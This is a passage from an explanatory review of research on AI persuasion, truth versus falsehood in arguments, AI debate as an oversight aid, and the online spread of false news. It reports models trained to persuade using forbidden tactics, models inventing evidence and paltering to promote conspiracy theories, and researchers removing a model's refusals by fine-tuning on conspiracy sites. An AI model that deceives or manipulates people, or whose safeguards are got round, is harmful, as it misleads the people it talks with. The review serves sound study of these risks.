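where k is the number of forbidden tactics. Against a juror who starts at 10 per cent, the largest possible gain is 0.9, so three forbidden tactics cancel out even a perfect result. The penalty cut the number of forbidden tactics by 57 per cent in the smaller model and 55 per cent in the larger one. Together with GPT-5.4-mini's honest speeches, it cut them by 72 and about 60 per cent.

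The penalty made the speeches much less persuasive. Under the penalty alone, training increased the change in the juror's belief by only 27 and 26 per cent, compared with about 75 and 130 per cent when only belief counted. Also starting from the honest speeches raised the increases to 31 and 48.5 per cent. A company that adopts the penalty will therefore have a less persuasive product than rivals that don't, at least with an audience as trusting as this juror.

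The penalty also mainly reduced bullying tactics, such as dictating the verdict, and was less effective at removing distortions of the evidence. After being taught to detect fabrications, the models identified false claims almost perfectly in a test but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

The auditor worked in unusually favourable conditions, because it could check every claim against the complete list of evidence. Human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of its verdicts in a sample of 30 games. Someone auditing a political advert has no such list and would first have to find out what is true. The penalty is therefore easiest to apply where a reliable record already exists, such as a product specification or a company's accounts.

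### How much persuasion training adds

Optimisation does not always make messages more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of three training stages by having 835 Americans read personalised arguments on ten political questions. The researchers began with a version of Llama whose developer had removed much of its tendency to refuse requests. Because it still sometimes refused to write persuasive text, they first trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the more persuasive one.

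Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. Preference optimisation, the stage most like choosing the best draft, added 0.03, which was not significant. Arguments from GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

These results are almost the reverse of Hackenburg and colleagues' findings, in which imitation added little and choosing the best reply helped. The model may have had little left to learn from the preference pairs, because Dalmiere and colleagues built them from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage. The participants also read fixed texts instead of holding a conversation. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the more persuasive texts were less truthful.

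Comparisons with human writers also suggest that language models are about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. An earlier and broader review, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It included AI communicators in general, such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and also found them about as persuasive as humans overall.

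An average near zero can hide large differences between results. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Models seemed to do better in conversations than with single messages, once the analysis accounted for the subject and the model. But the analysis had only 12 results with which to separate the effects of these factors, so the patterns it found may not hold up in new data.

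The averages are also out of date. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025, and the newest model in their data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The studies mostly tested general-purpose models with simple instructions, so they provide little evidence about systems trained to persuade. In a newer conference poster, *Leading and Misleading*, Hayes and Meader (2026) reported that AI authors beat human ones on every measure, although the difference was smaller for attitudes and behaviour than for other outcomes.

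A model that is only as persuasive as a person could still change which claims prevail, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. People who want to spread accurate information can use it too. The pooled averages don't separate arguments for true claims from arguments for false ones, so they can't show which side gains more.

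## Whether false arguments persuade as well as true ones

In several experiments, AI models argued for true claims to some people and for false claims to others. Arguments for false claims usually moved undecided listeners about as far as arguments for true ones. True claims had an advantage mainly when listeners were already confident of the right answer, when an opponent could reply, or when the model had to keep to accurate statements.

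### Two expectations

In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. Everyone depends on what others say, but speakers sometimes gain by deceiving, so listeners who believed everything would be easy to exploit. *Trust based on bias* explains that listeners notice whether a message contradicts itself or what they already know, and judge whether the speaker deserves trust. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, defended a similar view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If these defences work well, true claims should persuade better than false ones, because they usually have stronger evidence and are easier to defend without contradiction.

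But listeners can check a message only against what they already know. If a chatbot says that a laboratory closed suddenly in 1987, someone who has never heard of the laboratory can judge only whether the story sounds plausible. Chatbots also leave little time for checking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. If listeners can't check what they are told, false arguments should persuade as well as true ones, or better, because a liar can invent whatever evidence sounds best.

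### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The largest direct test is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. An AI model then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and only 2 per cent as true, so a model arguing for a theory was almost always arguing for a falsehood.

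The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and ended the conversation 99 per cent confident.

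The third experiment told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The fourth again allowed invention but used newer models:

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
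| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The newer models shifted people's beliefs more, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much per conversation. But persuasion did not rise with the share of claims that were false. That share was less than half as large for Claude as for Gemini, yet Claude raised belief by more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues that false claims add little to persuasion.

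True arguments may produce large changes in belief more often than false ones, a difference that averages do not show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that promoting a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it. Part of the difference may come from the scale, though, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who began at 65, for example, could drop 40 points but not gain 40.

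Participants showed little sign of noticing the lies. In the first two experiments, they rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, although the debunking model got slightly better ratings in a pooled analysis of all four experiments. A rough calculation shows why lies can go unnoticed. In the first two experiments, a model promoting a theory made about three false claims that a fact-checker could test. If a listener has a 10 per cent chance of spotting each one, the chance of spotting at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. If a better-informed listener has a 30 per cent chance of spotting each one, it is 66 per cent. Knowing the subject therefore makes people more likely to notice a lie, but few know much about a theory they are undecided about.

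### Requiring accuracy

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but barely affected its success at debunking them. Being honest therefore makes a sender much less persuasive when arguing for a falsehood than when arguing for the truth.

The instruction worked partly by changing which side the model took. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of the standard version's.

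The remaining effect came largely from paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Someone defending the theory about aircraft, for example, can truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens and that aircraft sometimes release chemicals to make rain. Both facts make the theory sound more likely, but neither is evidence for it. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Checking claims one at a time can't stop this, because people are misled by what the speaker leaves out and what they infer from the rest.

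A developer can also build a preference for accuracy into a model. When Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it complied in only 21 per cent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and openly refused in most of the rest. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average. The other three newer models followed the same instruction in at least 88 per cent of conversations. These results don't show whether models released since then would also refuse.

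### Correction

Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the AI might have lied to them. A new instance of GPT-4o read the conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99 per cent confident about chemical spraying ended at 10 per cent.

The false beliefs were therefore easy to undo, but the conditions were very favourable. The correction arrived within minutes, answered the particular claims the person had heard, and came with an admission of deception. People who encounter false claims elsewhere may never see a correction.

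In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory had a corrective conversation too, and their belief stayed low. The second model's task was to rebut false claims, not to defend the theory, so this result doesn't establish that truth has an advantage. A fairer comparison would have a second model argue for the theory after the first had debunked it. Without that test, whichever model spoke last may simply have had the advantage.

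### Belief and sharing

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a much larger effect than arguing for the theory. It reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. Arguments for the theory increased people's willingness to promote it by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

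When the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did. The ratio in the full sample was 28, in large part because GPT-5.2 usually debunked theories when asked to promote them.

Beliefs had moved about equally in the two groups, so belief change can't explain the gap. The gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued for. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say publicly, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone may privately suspect that a theory is true but hesitate to tell friends, while doubting it in public is less risky.

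In terms of the selection equation, true and false arguments persuaded about as many people, but those newly persuaded were more willing to pass on the true ones. This could matter a great deal, because most people hear a claim from other people, not from the AI that first made it. However, the posts were imaginary, for ethical reasons, and the participants were undecided people with no particular audience in mind. A committed believer whose friends also believe the theory may gain status by promoting it, as Acerbi's account of senders' goals would predict.

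### Advisers that are always wrong

People talk to the same chatbot many times, which should give them a chance to learn whether to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly physics and probability puzzles. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer.

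Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a record of being right every time in some groups and wrong every time in others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then adopted its answer in the experiments that used GPT-4.5. "Feedback" means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Participants' view on the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
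|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong adviser about as often as a consistently right one. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be chance. With feedback they learned, though not completely. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that had always been wrong as unreliable, but most of those who were unsure still took its advice. Some would probably have changed their answers without any advice, because they were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues put that rate at about 40 per cent for the unsure participants. Participants also couldn't tell whether the adviser was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

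Trust in the AI started high and fell only when feedback showed people its errors. People without feedback resisted false arguments more than true ones in the early conversations, where they held strong views, but they did not become more suspicious of the AI later. In Sperber's terms, they were somewhat vigilant about the content but did not use what they had noticed to judge the source.

This is a problem for many everyday uses of chatbots, because people often never learn whether an answer was right. The experiments probably overstate how easily people give in, because participants were not paid for accuracy and had little personal stake in physics puzzles. Most were also students at one American university.

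### Confidence in the right answer

Jones and colleagues then combined 677 AI conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. True arguments succeeded only about 1 percentage point more often than false ones among participants who began 50 per cent confident in their answer, but about 17 points more often among those who began 90 per cent confident.

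Confidence protected right answers much more than wrong ones. As initial confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the estimated chance of talking someone out of a right answer fell from 82 to 60 per cent, while the chance for a wrong answer fell only from 83 to 77 per cent. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people are vigilant about content. People who are confident and right often know a reason for their answer, which they can use to test the adviser's argument. But confidence does not guarantee knowledge, since 45 per cent of answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

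The advantage also depended on conversation. When the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons, true answers did no better than false ones. In conversation, the model sometimes gave up defending a false answer. One puzzle involved a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and the model sometimes had to argue that it would reach half its ten-day size on day five, when the right answer is day nine. The model gave up 54 per cent of the time. Across all the questions, it gave up in 8 per cent of conversations in which it argued for a false answer and in one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a true one. Without the conversations in which the model gave up, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence becomes stronger.

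The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The humans succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 per cent of the time, a gap that was not quite statistically significant. The truth advantage was clear only for human advisers, but the difference between their advantage and GPT-5's could be due to chance.

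The gap between true and false answers from human advisers may come partly from the difficulty of lying. It was widest when advisers had to argue against their original answer, at 74 per cent for true answers and 26 per cent for false ones. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56 and 43 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If people are bad at defending what they don't believe, listeners have some protection against human advisers that they may not have against a fluent model.

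AI models may have a similar weakness. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect described in its title. In Jones and colleagues' questions, the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so any advantage for truth could instead be an advantage for the model's own opinion. If so, a model that had learned a common misconception might argue better for it than for the truth.

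### Larger gaps in earlier studies

Some earlier results seem to show a much larger truth advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Participants chose the recommended answer 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

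Most of this gap would have existed without Claude's advice. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right, so they would often have agreed with honest advice and rejected deceptive advice anyway. Compared with them, people given honest advice were 12.2 percentage points more accurate, and people given deceptive advice were 15.1 points less accurate. Honest advice roughly doubled the odds of a right answer and deceptive advice roughly halved them, so by that measure neither had an advantage.

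Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success at arguing for right answers did not change significantly. Participants had a reason to pay attention because they earned money for correct answers, and their instructions warned that their partner might not be helpful.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment in which people saw news headlines with explanations from GPT-3 of why each was true or false. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But this could be because participants who had already judged a headline correctly had little room to change their ratings when an honest explanation agreed with them. Participants also showed some sign of vigilance, as deceptive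 explanations did less to make false headlines believable when their conclusions did not follow from their reasons.

### When someone argues back

A listener who can't spot a false claim may still benefit if the speaker's opponent can. Researchers looking for ways people could supervise very capable AI have tested this by having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge. They compare the result with what happens when a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong.

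More persuasive arguments seem to help judges reach the truth when both sides can argue, but mislead them when only one side does. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges did better when both debaters were more persuasive. The debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews earlier work in which judges with a single adviser agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate.

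*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while with a single adviser it fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The fall with a single adviser was largest among judges who began with mainstream scientific views, from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent.

In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about unfamiliar scientific topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The result is less secure than it looks, because the debate group had only about 90 judges and started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the rise could be a return towards 50 per cent,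 and the final score is not clearly better than guessing.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. When the instructions included no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse happened in panels of different models. So an AI system that reads arguments on someone's behalf won't necessarily favour the better one.

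Across these experiments, truth gained an advantage when something exposed the weakness of the false argument: the listener's own knowledge, an opponent, feedback on earlier advice or a rule that the speaker be accurate. Someone who privately asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has none of the first three and relies on the model's developer to impose the accuracy rule. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can do this. But the first conspiracy experiment used a model whose safeguards other people had removed, and a propagandist can remove them from any model that allows further training.

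## How true and false claims have spread online

People hear a false claim on a social platform only if someone posts it and others pass it on, whereas in a persuasion experiment the researchers decide who hears it. In the best-known study of how claims spread this way, Twitter users reposted false stories more readily than true ones. Yet most people saw few false stories, because a small minority did most of the sharing and viewing. AI-made fakes are a growing share of what users and fact-checkers catch, but the number caught doesn't show how many people see.

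### The Twitter study

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied Twitter (now X) from its launch in 2006 to 2017. They took verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and looked for replies that linked to those organisations' sites. From each reply, they traced the post it answered and everyone who had reposted that post. This produced about 126,000 cascades, involving about 3 million people. A cascade is the chain of reposts from one original post, so a story that ten people post separately has ten cascades. Many summaries mistakenly describe the 126,000 cascades as stories.

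Cascades, or chains of reposts, grew larger and faster when the claim was false. Those spreading true claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1 per cent of those spreading false claims routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political news spread furthest.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread further than true ones on Twitter, even though the people who spread them had fewer followers and had joined more recently. After allowing for such differences, the researchers estimated that users were 70 per cent more likely to repost a false story than a true one. Bots don't explain the gap, because false stories still spread further when the researchers removed every account that a detection program classed as a bot, and putting the bots back sped up true and false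 stories about equally.

Vosoughi and colleagues favor novelty as the explanation. They compared the stories with about 25,000 posts that a sample of users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False stories differed more from these earlier posts than true ones did, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. This fits Acerbi's argument that people who make up stories have more freedom than people who report facts, but Vosoughi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that novelty caused the reposts.

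### Contested stories only

The study left out news that nobody disputed. Fact-checkers rarely investigate whether a football match took place or who won an election. Poynter (2018) objected to the headline claim that false news travels faster than the truth, and suggested comparing "fact-checked news found to be true" with "fact-checked news found to be false". MIT Sloan's own press release, *False news spreads widely and easily* (2018), described the material as "contested news stories".

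This selection could exaggerate the advantage of falsehood. Fact-checkers have good reason to investigate false claims that are already popular, while the true claims they investigate are mostly ones that sounded doubtful. The sample may therefore compare popular false claims with atypical true ones.

Vosoughi and colleagues tested part of this objection. They used an algorithm to find rumours among 3 million English-language tweets from 2016, and three students checked 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. False ones again spread further and faster than true ones, so the fact-checkers' choices probably didn't create the original result. But this second sample was also limited to rumours and lacked ordinary, undisputed news.

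Measuring each cascade separately also hides how many people post a story independently. In the Twitter data, true stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades. If 2,000 people post a true story and each post reaches 5 people, the story reaches up to 10,000. A false story posted by 100 people, with each post reaching 50, reaches at most 5,000 despite its larger cascades. In an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, Adrien Friggeri and colleagues (2014) found that true rumours had more shares per rumour than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that result inconclusive because the sample was smaller and missed the rise in false news after 2013.

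### More infectious, by the same route

False stories on Twitter had larger cascades on average than true ones, and their cascades were also deeper and broader. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data and found that these differences in structure disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. They conclude that false stories are simply more "infectious", meaning that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on, rather than spreading through the network in a different way.

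Differences in the shape of cascades can result from differences in their size, as a small example shows. Suppose each sharer prompts R further reposts on average, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A cascade of three people is either a chain, in which the second person reposts from the first and the third from the second, or a star, in which both repost from the first. A chain has probability R²e^(−3R) and a star has probability R²e^(−3R)/2, so two-thirds of three-person cascades are chains, whether R is 0.2 or 0.9. A more infectious story produces more large cascades, but the mix of shapes among cascades of the same size doesn't change.

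However, infectiousness strongly affects the size of a cascade. If R is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) people. Raising R by 70 per cent, from 0.3 to 0.51, increases the average from 1.4 people to 2.0. The same percentage rise from 0.5 to 0.85 increases it from 2 to 6.7. A fairly modest difference in people's willingness to repost can therefore make a big difference to a story's reach, especially if the story already spreads well.

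If true and false cascades have the same shape, as Juul and Ugander's results suggest, a platform can't use shape to tell them apart. Restricting accounts with large followings would slow both equally, as Ugander explains in Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). The question is not entirely settled, since *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* (2020) argues that shape helps identify misleading stories.

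People have often misread the reanalysis as a refutation of the original study. In March 2022, an article in *Science* reported that the difference in reach had vanished, and the journalist Daniel Engber tweeted the news with delight. *Science* and Engber soon issued corrections. In *Sorry, I Lied About Fake News*, Engber (2022) writes that other users shared his mistaken tweet 28 more times while he was on the phone apologising to Juul.

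Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern on Facebook from the one seen on Twitter. Among about a billion posts that American adults had reshared around the 2020 election, misinformation spread more slowly than other content. It passed from person to person through a small number of very active users, while other posts spread mainly from Pages, the public accounts that organisations and celebrities use. The researchers suggest that the routes probably differed because Facebook's moderation concentrated on Pages and Groups.

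### How much false news people saw

False claims have an estimated 70 per cent advantage in reposting, but they have not come close to replacing true ones. If they had that advantage in every round of the selection equation, true claims would fall from 80 per cent of the total to 22 per cent after five rounds and 2 per cent after ten. But most cascades die out quickly, reporters add new true stories every day, and the estimate doesn't cover the undisputed news that makes up most of what people read.

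*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found that during the 2017 French presidential election, users shared the average fake story 27.3 times and the average article debunking one 7.1 times. But these fake stories were still rare, with only 4,888 shares in a collection of 60 million tweets, or about one tweet in 12,000. The researchers relied on a list of fake stories compiled by the newspaper *Le Monde*, so they may have missed many others, as well as debunking articles from other newspapers.

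*Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* reports that 10 per cent of tweets linking to news outlets led to fake news and another 15 per cent to extremely biased news. A minority of very active users inflated these figures, and the combined share fell from 25 to 12 per cent after adjusting for how much each user tweeted.

The number of tweets sent doesn't show what people saw. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) estimated exposure by matching about 16,000 Twitter accounts to US voter records and collecting posts from the accounts those voters followed. One per cent of the voters accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 campaign, and 0.1 per cent accounted for nearly 80 per cent of shares of content from those sources. The study could identify which posts were available to a user, but not which ones the user read.

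Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2020) looked beyond Twitter to television and browsing on computers and phones. They estimated that fake news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media consumption, the lowest figure in the range that Acerbi cites. News of every kind made up at most 14.2 per cent of that consumption, so fake news was about 1 per cent of the news people consumed.

Total counts can make the spread of fake news during the 2016 US presidential campaign look much worse than per-person figures do. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of research on online behaviour, cites a database of 156 fake articles about the candidates, which people shared 38 million times. That is about one share for every six or seven of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States. The review also cites an estimate that the average adult read and remembered at least one fake article during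 the campaign.

Most of these studies classify whole publishers as fake or reliable, because nobody can check millions of articles. This method counts an accurate weather report on a hoax site as fake, and a false claim in a respected newspaper as reliable. It also misses a politician's lie on television and a doctored picture that doesn't link to any site. The studies are therefore good evidence that few people read hoax sites, but weaker evidence that few people encounter falsehoods.

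### Whether the threat is overstated

Several researchers have concluded from figures like these that the alarm about misinformation has gone too far. After the Twitter study appeared, the network scientist Duncan Watts called panic about fake news on Twitter "the wrong reaction" because most people overwhelmingly consume real news, according to Popular Science's *Our brains love spreading lies all over the internet*. *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), by Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, lists the idea that falsehoods spread faster than the truth as a common misconception, partly because the evidence concerns contested news. In his November 2026 summary of his research, Acerbi writes that people are generally wary learners, and that those who consider misinformation a serious problem tend to think other people are gullible but not themselves.

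Acerbi would rather improve the whole supply of information than concentrate on fake news. In a hypothetical example of this reasoning, a reader sees 1,000 news items, of which 10 are false. The reader believes 3 of the false items and wrongly disbelieves 200 of the 990 true ones. Removing every false item would correct 3 mistakes, but persuading the reader to accept one more true item in every hundred would correct about 10. The weakness of this argument is that some mistakes matter more than others. One of the 3 could be a belief that a safe vaccine is deadly, while most of the 200 might concern things the reader will never need to know.

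Excessive alarm about misinformation may make people distrust accurate news. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in which 80 per cent of people were concerned about political misinformation and 48 per cent said it had affected their trust in institutions. The poll can't show how much of that effect came from misinformation itself and how much came from hearing about it.

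Critics reply that low averages hide the people most at risk. One per cent of American adults is about 2.5 million people, enough to cause a disease outbreak or harass every election official in the country. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024) argue that average exposure is low and that commentators blame algorithms too much, since false and inflammatory content mostly reaches a small fringe who are strongly motivated to seek it out. But they want platforms to be held accountable for what they show that fringe. They also call for more research outside the United States and Western Europe, because the low exposure figures come largely from those places.

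Committed audiences may share falsehoods for reasons other than believing them. Killian McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets. Links to unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones, and outrage encouraged sharing of unreliable news at least as much as sharing of trustworthy news. In their experiments, people were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it. If people share a story to express anger or loyalty, knowing that it is false may not stop them. The finding also supports the suggestion that false content has a modest advantage because it is easier to make outrageous.

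A stronger criticism concerns material that misleads without being false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected American Facebook users in early 2021. They tested some headlines in experiments, predicted the effect of the others, and multiplied each effect by the number of views. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged vaccination more per view than unflagged ones, but flagged stories received only 0.3 per cent of the views. In total, unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged stories did.

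One of the most viewed stories was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that officials were investigating. More than 50 million people saw it on Facebook. Readers could easily conclude that the vaccine was dangerous, though such deaths were extremely rare. As with paltering, true statements could mislead readers, but the newspaper need not have intended this.

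The vaccine study supports the sceptics' claim that fake news has little total effect because so few people see it. But accurate items can still add up to a false impression, as with the diet reviews. Someone could pick the most frightening of thousands of accurate reports, have a model write a headline for each, and mislead a large audience without adding to the counts of false news. The figure of 46 depends on experiments that measured intentions, and nobody knows how many people actually skipped a vaccination.

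### AI-made fakes on X

Research on AI-made falsehoods has relied heavily on X's Community Notes, short explanations that users attach to misleading posts. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 whose notes other users had rated helpful. They used a language model to find the notes that said AI had made the content, which covered 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3 per cent.

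The AI posts received 16 per cent more reposts and 19 per cent more likes than other misleading posts, after the researchers allowed for topic, tone, type of media and the author's following. Entertainment made up 19 per cent of the AI posts and 10 per cent of the others, while health made up 4 per cent and 11 per cent. The accounts that shared the AI posts tended to be newer and have fewer followers, though they still averaged about 596,000, compared with 882,000 for other accounts. A few huge accounts probably raise both averages.

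These comparisons are between two kinds of misleading post, so they can't show whether AI-made falsehoods spread further than true posts.

The timing of notes may account for some of the extra reposts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports that a note slows a post's spread, and AI posts wait longer for one. In their newer collection of posts with notes, Chrysidis and colleagues found that the typical AI video went 11.3 hours before its first note, compared with 9.1 hours for a real video with a false caption. The gap for images was similar. Popularity also affects which posts get notes. If users overlook AI fakes until they become very popular, the unpopular ones are missing from the data and the average AI fake seems to spread more than it does.

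Likes and reposts also measure different reactions. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI posts attracted mainly likes, while real pictures with false captions attracted relatively more replies and reposts. Someone who likes an AI video of a politician dancing may know it is fake. A real photograph captioned as if it came from a different war is more likely to start an argument about what happened.

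Drolsbach and colleagues also had a language model rate how believable each post was. It gave the lowest rating to 77 per cent of the AI posts and 62 per cent of the others. This is weak evidence that AI fakes are less convincing, because the most convincing ones are the least likely to get a note. The researchers had also told the model that every post was misleading, which may have lowered all its ratings.

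The same problem probably makes 7.3 per cent an underestimate of AI's share of misleading posts. Even when users add a note, it may not mention AI. In the newer collection, about 40 per cent of notes on AI images and 47 per cent of notes on AI videos did not explicitly mention it. Chrysidis and colleagues had a model examine the post and its media as well as the wording of the note. But they included notes that other users had not approved, so some of the posts may not have been misleading. They also had to leave out posts that X or their authors had deleted, which could include some of the worst fakes.

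Automatic detectors can't yet fill the gap. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images, half of them AI-made. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, recognised 55 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the real ones. If a is the true share of AI images, a detector with these error rates would report

0.55a + 0.15(1 − a)

A survey based on such a detector would overstate the share of AI fakes while they were rare and understate it once they were common. It would report 17 per cent when the true share was 5 per cent, and 39 per cent when the true share was 60 per cent. The detector's false alarms and missed fakes cancel out only when the true share is about 25 per cent.

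AI images also became harder to detect over time. One specialised detector recognised 75 per cent of those from early 2023 but only 39 per cent of those from late 2025. Since the test used images that people had already identified as AI-made, the detectors may do even worse on fakes nobody has noticed.

### What fact-checkers find

Professional fact-checkers report larger shares. The charity Full Fact says in *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, that AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. The change was quick. Press Gazette's article on the UK election of July 2024 was titled *Politicians' claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy*. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of its fact checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025).

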